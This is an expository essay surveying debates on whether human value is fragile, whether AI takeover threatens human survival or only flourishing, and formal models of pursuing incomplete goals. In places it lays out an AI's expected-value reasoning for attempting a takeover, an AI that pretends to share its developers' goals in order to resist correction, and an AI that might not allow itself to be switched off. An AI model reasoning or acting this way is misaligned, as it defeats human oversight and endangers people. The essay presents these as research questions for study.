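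Having several AIs could make human survival more or less likely. People might survive if even one AI wanted to protect them and the others left its territory alone. But if attacking were easier than defending, a single AI that wanted to kill everyone might succeed.

### Why takeover does not depend on fragility

Carlsmith argues that whether an AI would try to take over the world is a separate question from what it would do with the world, and that Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value is mainly about the second question. People often treat the fragility of value as a reason to expect that AIs will seize power.

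An AI that could take over with almost no effort or risk might do so to get the last 1% of what it wants, even if it were already quite happy with a world that humans run. Even an AI with excellent values might do this, perhaps by methods that broke no law or moral rule, unless its values included a strong objection to taking power. The fragility of values explains why people would dislike the result, but it isn't needed to explain the takeover.

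Fragility matters more if a takeover might fail. Carlsmith points out that it works in both directions, so if people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find theirs worthless too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI assigns a value of 100 to a future it controls and 0 to a failed takeover, and has no objection to the methods it would use. If it assigns 99 to a future that humans control, it gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it assigns 5 to that future, any chance above 5% is enough.

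Fragility could therefore put survival at risk indirectly, by giving AIs a reason to gamble on a conflict that might kill people, even when the AIs would probably lose. People could make the gamble less attractive by promising AIs some of what they want, as long as the AIs believed the promise. In the example, if the promise raised the value of the human-run future from 5 to 60, the AI would gain from gambling only if its chance of success was above 60%. An AI that cared mostly about the next few days would also have little reason to gamble, since people could not reshape the universe in that time.

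### Whether human values are fragile relative to each other

The extremal Goodhart argument has no threshold below which a difference in values stops mattering. People's values differ too, so the argument appears to apply to them as well. Carlsmith asks whether most humans are, in effect, paperclip maximizers from each other's point of view.

Some of Yudkowsky's own examples support this. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. If they would still hold these views after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, think much like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, a classical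 utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, you can take any line because they all follow the same route. Further on they split, and one ends in Richmond while another ends in Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but if each group shaped the universe by its own values, the results would be very different.

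Disagreements like these can have two causes, which Carlsmith treats as separate claims:

- *Value fragility*: if two agents would endorse slightly different values after reflection, a future that one of them optimized intensely would be worth little to the other.
- *Non-convergent reflection*: two people who start with slightly different psychologies would end up endorsing different values, however long they thought.

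People might all arrive at the same values after enough thought, even if any small remaining difference would be disastrous, or they might never agree and still be quite satisfied with each other's ideal futures. But if small differences are disastrous and people would never fully agree, you should expect to find almost anyone else's ideal future close to worthless. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make you distrust your future self, because your values might shift a little after you read a book or fall in love.

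Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He believes that a great many humans with this much power would do far better than paperclips, both at leaving people alive and at making the future a nice place to live. If he's right, then either people's values converge on reflection or small differences matter less than the argument implies. Convergence is convenient to believe, but he points out that nobody has yet defended it properly. The AI case may still be worse, because AIs could differ from humans much more than humans differ from each other. But then the size of the difference matters, and we can't use an argument that condemns every difference to work out which ones are too large.

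The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finds two arguments in the book. The first, about survival, is that you can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is much more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. The second, about flourishing, is that joy and other valuable states of mind are rare, so AIs are unlikely to have them. Hanson objects that both arguments would apply equally well to human descendants whose minds had changed through culture or natural selection. He also doubts that joy is rare, that you can learn nothing from training, and that people can influence AIs only at the start.

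A commenter replied to Hanson that most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, but that this doesn't mean every change to an engine ruins it. An engineer who understands the engine and wants it to run can often change it safely, while someone who alters the blueprint at random will soon break it. The analogy supports Yudkowsky's argument only if training an AI is more like random alteration than like engineering. Training is partly like both, because developers choose what to reward and fix the failures they notice, but do not fully understand the system they are changing.

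### Whether learned values go wrong in the same way

Grace questions what counts as a small error. Yudkowsky's examples each leave out an entire value, as someone might after spending an hour trying to list everything that matters. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Machine learning systems also make errors with faces, but they rarely omit the nostrils. So Grace expects values that an AI learned from many examples to be much closer to human values than ones someone wrote down. She thinks even a written description might get quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

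The most popular reply was that "close" has no settled definition. Two descriptions of human values might seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in the terms an AI uses internally. The commenter thought value might not be very fragile if you measure errors in human concepts, but that it certainly is by many mathematically simple measures of distance. Nobody knows which measure matters for a real AI.

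Another commenter proposed checking whether the image a trained classifier rates as most cat-like looks like a cat. If it does, perhaps an AI's idea of a perfect future would look good to us. When researchers adjust an image to excite part of a neural network as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange fine-grained patterns. But when Carlsmith asked current AI systems for a maximally cat-like image, he got reasonable pictures of cats. He isn't sure which test is fairer. Asking may not reveal the true maximum, just as people don't necessarily know which food they would find tastiest, and nobody knows what pictures the adjustment method would produce with a human brain.

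The commenters ended up arguing about what safety researchers should try to show. One side predicted that systems with richer data would learn most human concepts well, and thought this was useful to know even if no one could prove it. The other side compared AI safety to designing the world's largest bridge, where no engineer would rely on smaller bridges having stayed up. The comparison is a good reason to demand more evidence before building a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that learned values would be far from human ones.

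Fragility is how sensitive an outcome is to an error, and Turner thought both sides had overlooked that it depends on the kind of error and on what happens afterwards. The same flawed picture of human values could be disastrous in an AI that maximizes and harmless in one that optimizes mildly. People who expect a single AI to take over quickly will say that value is fragile, while those who expect many limited systems and gradual change will say it is not, and their only underlying disagreement may be about the speed of AI progress.

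In a discussion with Turner, the commenter who had asked about closeness sketched a way to make this precise. Suppose that the world is as good as it can be, and that an error moves it a small distance *dᵢ* in each of several independent directions. The loss of value is then about

loss ≈ ½ (λ₁*d*₁² + λ₂*d*₂² + …)

where each λ measures how sharply value falls in that direction. Moving one unit in a direction where λ is 0.02 costs only 0.01, while the same move where λ is 200 costs 100. An error that altered the style of future buildings might lie in a very flat direction, and one that altered the oxygen in the air would lie in a very steep one. The sketch has many limitations, as its inventor said, and it says nothing about errors as large as the ones Yudkowsky imagines. But it does show why an error's size alone can't tell you whether people would survive it or whether the future would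 still be good.

Grace's other reply is that people may have time to correct mistakes. If AI gradually becomes part of the world's systems, the outcome depends on whether people can improve AIs' values faster than AIs gain influence. Many powerful things, including some companies and political processes, already don't share most people's values, and laws and social pressure hold them roughly in check. She does not find it obvious that imperfect AI would be worse than these.

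Correction would help with both targets, but only if the AI's errors are visible. One commenter pointed out that an AI that only pretended to share its developers' goals could also try to stop people from correcting it. Another worried that people would fix the obvious problems and then be stuck with the rest, because they might never get as good a chance again.

### Whether an AI treats its values as something to maximize

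Turner's main objection concerns the picture of a mind that scores every possible plan and picks the highest. If the scoring contains any mistake, some plan will score highly because of it, and the problem gets worse as the number of plans grows. When you choose the option you estimate to be best, you tend to choose one you have overestimated, which is known as the *optimizer's curse*.

Turner thinks real values do not work like this. He describes someone who values candy as having thousands of small learned tendencies, such as reaching for candy when it is in sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. If you removed one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy", the person would still value candy. Two students can both care about school even if one is more interested in grades and the other in learning. Their values influence which plans they think of, but neither searches through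 every imaginable plan for the one that would activate those values most strongly.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, but a clever enough son would then look for ways to fool her. Or she could make him care about working hard, and he would have no reason to fool anyone. If he realized that a line of thought would trick him into being lazy, he would avoid it, because being tricked would mean doing less work. Turner expects the same of an AI that cares about making diamonds. It might misjudge a plan by accident, but it would not look for plans that fooled it into thinking it had made diamonds.

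This is a good answer to the claim that an AI's values have to be perfect in every detail, but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky's examples. A mind that has no taste for novelty isn't fooling itself when it repeats one experience forever, since that is what it wants. Turner's AI avoids betraying its own values, but those values could be missing something that people need. He accepts that if a superintelligence mainly valued something like paperclips, did not care about people and optimized the whole future hard, everyone would die. He also says he does not yet have a satisfactory account, in code, of how such a reflective agent would plan.

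If Turner is right, both targets allow more error than the view of AI as a score-maximizer suggests. An AI with a rough but real concern for living people could act on it reliably, as people act on their own rough values. Developers would still have to give it that concern, and to get flourishing as well, they would have to make it care about most of the other things people value.

### Whether a safe AI has to want the right future at all

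In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith mostly accepts that value is fragile but disputes how much this matters for safety. He grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for its own long-term goals, and those goals are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, rather than a *sovereign*, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that they would trust to run the universe without correction. The behavior he wants is close to what researchers call *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct or shut down the system.

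Such an AI needs motives that rule out certain actions, and Carlsmith thinks these motives tolerate more error than goals for the whole future do. Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty, while another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. The second AI may well behave honestly in new situations too, because the two concepts overlap in nearly all the cases that come up. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some odd statements count as lies and both still be trustworthy.

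He compares this to the difference between recognizing a cat and creating the most cat-like image possible. A system can recognize cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is rather strange, but a search for the most cat-like image will tend to bring out that strangeness. Honest people generally use honesty to filter out options that involve lying, then choose among the rest for other reasons, without trying to be as honest as possible. Even if the most honest and most schmonest actions were very different, there is no particular reason to think that either would involve taking over the world.

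Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value but none for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change to an AI's rules for choosing actions would probably lead it to seize power. He does see ways corrigibility could fail. An AI that also pursues long-term results for its users might find harmful methods that its rules do not cover, or might care too little about the rules when a lot is at stake. It may also behave differently the first time it has a real opportunity to take power. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on poorly understood motives in very powerful AIs, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which people can still restrict and test.

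His proposal is mainly about avoiding takeover, so it addresses survival more directly than flourishing. An AI that reliably followed instructions would leave people in charge, and whether the future was good would depend on what they asked for.

Yudkowsky no longer bases much of his argument on a near miss either. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that his 2025 book with Soares does not rely heavily on fragility because current methods are too crude to get that close to human values. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but are best satisfied, outside it, by something very different from what its developers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love, fun and novelty but not music. An error that large could threaten survival as well as flourishing, but whether training will produce it depends on how machine learning works, not on whether human values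 are fragile.

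## How rare good futures are among those in which people survive

Even if people stay in charge of their AIs, they could still miss out on most of the value the future could hold. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that they probably would, unless some of them tried to learn what is best and worked to bring it about. The essay considers only futures in which humanity has avoided catastrophe, so it is entirely about flourishing.

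### How to score a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a score of 0 and a *best feasible future* a score of 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future that scores above 0.9 is a *eutopia*, and one above 0.5 is *mostly great*.

Scores between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a best feasible future) come from comparing futures with gambles. A future scores 0.1 if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

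The essay defines the target as narrow if a mostly great future would have less than about a 1% chance of happening, assuming people survive but try no harder than today to promote the best outcomes. This measures the target by its share of outcomes, weighted by probability, so nobody has to decide how to count arrangements of atoms.

*Easy eutopia* is the view that the target is wide. It is appealing because of futures like the one Moorhouse and MacAskill call *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would think it crazy to give up this future for a 10% chance of something better and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is probably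 wrong.

### Mistakes that nobody would notice

They list more than a dozen mistakes that a rich and free society could make, any of which might cost most of the future's value. On many of these issues there is no safe choice, because each option looks disastrous to somebody:

| Issue | What people might do | Who would think most of the value was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Keep it small and give everyone a superb life | Those who add up everyone's wellbeing |
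| Wellbeing | Fill the future with minds in constant bliss | Those who also value friendship, knowledge and freedom |
| Wellbeing | Live rich lives of effort and achievement | Those who think only pleasant experience matters |
| Digital minds | Own them like any other software | Those who think nobody should own a being that matters morally |
| Digital minds | Give them votes, so that they soon outvote humans | Those who think human values have special importance |
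| Space | Leave most star systems untouched | Those who would rather see them full of good lives |

People survive in every row, and most of them might be perfectly content.

History gives some reason to take these mistakes seriously. For thousands of years, most people lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

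The list shows that no future would satisfy every moral view, but it doesn't show that good futures are rare on any particular view. Someone who cares only about happiness and freedom might find just a couple of rows worrying. To conclude from a long list of possible mistakes that the target is narrow, you also have to say how much damage each mistake does.

### Whether goods multiply or add up

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Yudkowsky's fragility argument makes a similar assumption about an AI's goals, but here people make the mistakes themselves. In their simplest model, value is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

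value = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future with *N* factors is 0.5ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five. As in the fragility argument, one bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

To compare this with survival, suppose that one of five factors is how safe the world is for human life, and that people survive whenever it is above 0.2. They then survive 80% of the time, whichever way the factors combine. The size of the flourishing target depends heavily on whether value is the product of the factors or their average:

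| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of the future | 3% | 50% |
| Median value | 0.9% | 50% |
| Chance of exceeding half the maximum | About 1 in 1,330 | 1 in 2 |
| Survival target is larger by a factor of | About 1,060 | 1.6 |
| Extra bits needed for flourishing | About 10 | 0.7 |

The maximum in this table is a perfect score on every factor, which almost never happens. If you instead define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, its value under the product model is about 0.64, and about 1 in 160 futures reach half of that. Under the average model, 62% of futures reach half of the best feasible value. The gap between the two targets therefore shrinks a little, but it still comes almost entirely from whether the factors are multiplied or averaged.

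Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives go well except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. Such a person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to that of a typical person than to that of someone whose life goes well in every respect. This is evidence against treating value as a simple average of its factors, but it doesn't support a pure product either, since few people would say that such a life is worth almost nothing. For many goods, the truth is probably somewhere in between, and the factors that people would add to the list may matter less than the ones they thought of first.

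The estimates also depend on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get population ethics right would probably treat digital minds well too. If all five factors always had the same score, with each factor's average unchanged, the mean value of the future would rise from 3% to 17%, and the chance of exceeding half the maximum would rise from 1 in 1,330 to about 1 in 8.

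The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay. If value is the product of many factors, the future will be almost worthless even if one of them is fixed, because people will still get many others wrong. Shulman thinks there is much more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining reliably lead people to a good future. In those worlds the priority is to avoid a disaster that would prevent this, such as a permanent dictatorship by an AI or a human with strange aims.

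MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are 100 factors, but may not if there are five. In the model, perfecting one of five factors doubles the mean value from 3% to 6%. Perfecting one of 100 also doubles the mean, but leaves it practically zero. He added that people could try to improve all the factors together, and Moorhouse pointed out that correlation between the factors helps a lot.

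### Whether value keeps growing with resources

A more systematic way to judge the size of the target is to ask how the best achievable value depends on the resources available.

On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, make a future twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be about one 20-billionth as good as one that filled them all. Spreading further might not be enough, because the best use of resources may be far better than most other good uses. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epileptic seizures. If the value of experiences varies this much, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable universe for almost exactly the right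 thing.

On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling, which a happy civilization might soon approach. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity probably contributes a minute fraction of the total, since other civilizations are likely to exist somewhere. Humanity's contribution then spans such a short piece of the value curve that the piece is almost a straight line, so in practice this view behaves like a linear one.

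If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is fairly low, the answer depends on how good and bad things combine. Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *f* a function that levels off. There are two options:

- *Separate*: value = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)
- *Joint*: value = *f*(*g* − *b*)

For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) for positive amounts, and let one unit of good be a common-sense utopia around a single star, which then scores 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilization that fills all 10²² reachable stars but puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, so *g* is about 10²² and *b* is 1. The joint method gives almost exactly 1. The separate method gives about 0.5, because a single star system of bad things cancels half the value of everything else. Under the separate method, a future must therefore contain almost nothing bad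 to count as mostly great.

Only the joint view makes a good future easy to achieve, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. If happiness elsewhere exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding one common-sense utopia would be enough to make the future mostly great. The joint view may also favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one if badness has no limit. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, one reader proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a number that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill agreed this avoids the sudden jump but thought it would probably still favor extinction.

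Linear views have the equally awkward implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this harder to accept than the problems with the joint view has a reasonable case for easy eutopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who is unsure which view is right and divides their confidence equally among one linear view and two bounded ones. If common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, it averages 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than people had thought. With this way of averaging, that discovery would have cut the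 linear view's influence on ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give linear views more weight, though they are wary of strong conclusions.

MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view of his own, which came out of work with Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid some old paradoxes about population size. According to Forethought's newsletter, total value has an upper limit on this view because the variety of possible experiences is limited. That limit might still be hard to reach, since a vast number of people who all lived the same blissful life would cover very little of that variety.

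### Whether people would find a narrow target anyway

People might be likely to reach even a very narrow target if they aimed for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether most people would eventually agree on what is best and want to bring it about. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Like the train lines in Carlsmith's analogy, people's aims could split once they have plenty of these things and start to pursue what they value for its own sake.

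AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and find better moral arguments, but people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, or ignore advice they dislike. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since each extra luxury is worth less to someone who already has many, but billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could plausibly earn each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if objective moral truths exist, they may be too strange to motivate most people. If no such truths exist, people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values.

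They are more hopeful about bargaining. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a small minority were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the majority's wishes take few resources to satisfy. Two groups with linear views would struggle to make such a deal, since each wants all the galaxies for a different purpose.

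Threats could also undermine bargaining. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them to extort resources from someone who does. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good on views that give more weight to suffering. Bargaining also requires that people with good values hold some power. If an AI kept people alive but powerless, they would have little to trade.

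In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely.

### How much there is to gain from each target

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares the two problems using figures close to his own views. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and *F* is the average value of the future if we do. He sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.08.

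- If people eliminated the risk of catastrophe, the value would rise to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- If they made every surviving future as good as possible, it would rise to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times larger. In general, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) ÷ [(1 − *S*)*F*]

It is 361 if *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, but only 1.9 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%. If *S* is lower than *F*, catastrophe is the larger problem. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

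MacAskill's *S* is lower than the chance that people stay alive, because it also excludes futures in which an AI with worthless goals takes control but lets people live. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas, and counts this as an existential catastrophe. Suppose such futures make up half of the 20% chance of catastrophe in MacAskill's figures. People would then survive 90% of the time, but the average future in which they survive would be worth only about 9% of the best. The gain from flourishing would be about 92 times the gain from survival.

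Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) treats a future as a catastrophe if its value is bound to end up within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On linear views, even a common-sense utopia would therefore count as a failure to survive if it could never leave the solar system.

Some readers objected that humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. The *Supplement* assumes that nobody can affect this later risk, so the risk shrinks both gains equally and the ratio stays at 36. But people may be able to affect it, for example by settling other planets. If humanity, having survived this century, has a 50% chance of lasting after it, the overall chance of lasting security is 40% and the ratio falls to 6. If the chance of lasting after this century is only 10%, lasting security becomes the larger problem.

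The comparison also treats *S* and *F* as unrelated. Forethought illustrates the problem with two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is probably in a badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average, rather than the 10% average across both kinds. This makes preventing catastrophe look even less valuable by comparison.

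The calculation assumes that the average future is better than extinction, and it measures only the size of each problem, not how difficult it is to solve. MacAskill considers the second limitation the strongest objection to working on flourishing. Stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic is a fairly clear task, but nobody knows how to stop people from making a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now.

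### Falling short of the best

A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best one might still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has ever known, though such a low score can make it sound bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, Moorhouse called this a potential "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill had framed the question.

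Another participant questioned whether a narrow target is worth aiming for. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves compare the target to a small, distant island that a ship bound for it will probably miss. The participant preferred to improve society's ability to make steady progress, wherever that leads. MacAskill's practical advice is similar. He warns against committing to any particular vision of an ideal future, and wants a society that keeps many options open and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. The two approaches could still conflict if society reached a very pleasant state and had to decide whether to stay there for good.

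## What happens as an incomplete goal is pursued harder

A society that doubts its direction can stop and reconsider, but an AI with a fixed goal has no reason to. A gap between its goal and people's true values may therefore do more damage as the AI becomes more capable. Several groups of researchers have modeled this mathematically, but they mostly consider the total loss of value, so it takes extra work to see what their results imply for survival and for flourishing.

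### Features that the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features people care about, such as health or freedom. People always want more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible level. People give the AI a goal that counts only some of the features, and the AI changes the world step by step to score higher on that goal.

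Their basic theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal will be at its lowest level. To prove this, suppose a missing feature were above its lowest level. The AI could reduce it slightly without lowering its score, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the goal includes. That would raise its score, so the state wasn't final.

Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources to divide among keeping people alive, preserving their freedom to run their own lives, and increasing its factories' output, which is the AI's own aim. People survive if at least 1 unit goes to keeping them alive.

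| The AI's goal | Survival | Freedom | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much output as possible | 0 | 0 | 10 | Extinction |
| The same, but with at least 1 unit for survival | 1 | 0 | 9 | Survival without flourishing |
| The same, but with at least 3 units for freedom as well | 1 | 3 | 6 | People live and keep some control |

Adding one condition keeps people alive and uses a tenth of the budget, but it does nothing to protect freedom. Flourishing would need many more conditions, including some for things nobody has thought to list, and anything left out goes to zero. The survival condition also has to be accurate, because the AI supplies exactly the minimum. If its developers mistakenly wrote "at least 0.9 units", everyone would die.

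The theorem assumes that the AI can always turn a feature missing from its goal into something it wants. This might not be true at first. If the factories needed human workers, cutting the resources that kept people alive would lower output, so the AI would look after its workers until it could replace them.

Total value can rise for a while before it falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommendation system whose designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total eventually fell below its starting point whichever two of these the goal counted. Experiments on language models have found a similar rise and fall.

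One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to stop the AI from changing anything its goal leaves out. Suppose the world starts with 2 units for survival, 3 for freedom, 1 for output and 4 unused. An AI that had to leave survival and freedom alone could still use the 4 unused units to raise output to 5, and nobody would lose anything. This would keep people alive but hold freedom at its present level, which might be well short of what a good future needs. It is also hard to make an AI leave something alone without specifying what that thing is.

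The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. At regular intervals, people assess the world and give the AI a new goal that counts whatever now matters most per unit of resources. This reliably improves things if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If people combine the two remedies in the right way, the world approaches the best possible state. But an AI willing to destroy a great deal for a tiny gain could do serious harm before anyone reacted, so the safest response is to switch it off immediately.

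### When a lower limit reduces the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also try to show that pursuing an incomplete goal can make things arbitrarily bad. Their argument requires a condition called *compactness*, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level. Under this condition, the loss has no limit if a feature missing from the goal can fall far enough.

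In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. He imagines a world whose value is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An AI that cares only about happiness ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so you can't use it to predict whether the AI will leave you worse off than before.

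Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out any values that set a limit on how bad things can get. Someone who scores survival as 1 and extinction as 0, and cares about nothing else, has such values. The theorem about unlimited losses therefore does not apply when survival is a yes-or-no matter. The simpler theorem, that features missing from the goal fall to their lowest level, still applies.

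Neth replaces compactness with two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one of the missing features is above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one missing feature is above its lowest level today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than today.

The AI's final state falls short of the best one if Minimal Balance holds, and is worse than the present if Actual Balance holds.

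These conditions apply differently to the two targets. Actual Balance is hard to deny if a goal leaves out survival, because people are alive today and almost everyone would judge a world without them to be worse. Someone who would welcome a civilization of non-human minds might disagree. Actual Balance is open to dispute if the goal leaves out only freedom, since someone might prefer comfortable lives arranged by AIs to today's world, with its poverty and disease. Minimal Balance is much easier to accept in that case, since the best possible future probably includes some freedom. So leaving out freedom would probably keep people from the best future, but whether it would leave them worse off than today depends on what they value.

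Raising the lower limit on something the AI ignores reduces the damage. Suppose beauty in Neth's example could not fall below 2. The AI would then stop at 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. The shortfall from the best state would be 0.64 instead of 2.40, even though the AI still pursued only happiness.

A limit like this can fully solve the survival problem, because people either have enough to live on or they do not. For flourishing, it only reduces the loss, and each missing feature needs its own limit. Nothing in nature stops the resources people live on from falling to zero, so someone would have to build the survival limit into the AI.

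All these results concern the final state, not how quickly the AI reaches it. Neth therefore suggests that people pursue a proxy while it helps and stop when things get worse. But he points out that people may not notice the decline in time, that it may have another cause, and that an AI may not let anyone switch it off.

Another difficulty with survival is that the number of living people may not fall until everyone dies at once. In the budget example, an AI could reduce people's resources from 5 units to 1.1 without a single death, and its next small step would kill everyone. People would notice the danger earlier if they also measured how well everyone was living.

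### How many mistakes a goal can contain

A goal can include everything people care about and still contain mistakes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a disastrous goal could pass a test of how closely an AI's goal agrees with human values. In their scenario, researchers train an AI, give it this test, and release it if it passes.

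They define an *optimizer* as a rule that takes a goal, an amount of power and a starting probability for each state of the world, and produces new probabilities. It has to meet these conditions:

1. With no power, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. More power never lowers the expected score on the goal.
3. As power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.

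For example, the *Boltzmann optimizer* multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*ᵏˢ, where *k* is the optimizer's power and *s* is the state's score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that controls two switches at a railroad junction. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI's goal matches these scores except that it gives the crash a 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer produces a crash with these probabilities:

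| Power (*k*) | Correct goal | Goal with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 14% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 70% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 99% |

The mistake makes a modest difference at low power but determines the outcome at high power, even though three of the four scores are exactly right.

A proxy goal is *catastrophic* by their definition if unlimited power drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever the optimizer. A goal that leads to disaster with only some optimizers does not meet this demanding definition.

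In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true score from 0 to 1. The AI passes the test if its goal gives the wrong score to no more than a certain share of them. If people's values have at least three different levels, a catastrophic goal can pass exactly when

tolerated share of mistakes ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) ÷ number of states

where a perfect state is one with a true score of 1. A catastrophic goal has to underrate every perfect state, because otherwise some optimizer could settle on one that the goal still rated as perfect. It also has to overrate at least one of the worst states. If people consider no state perfect, as at the junction, a single mistake is enough.

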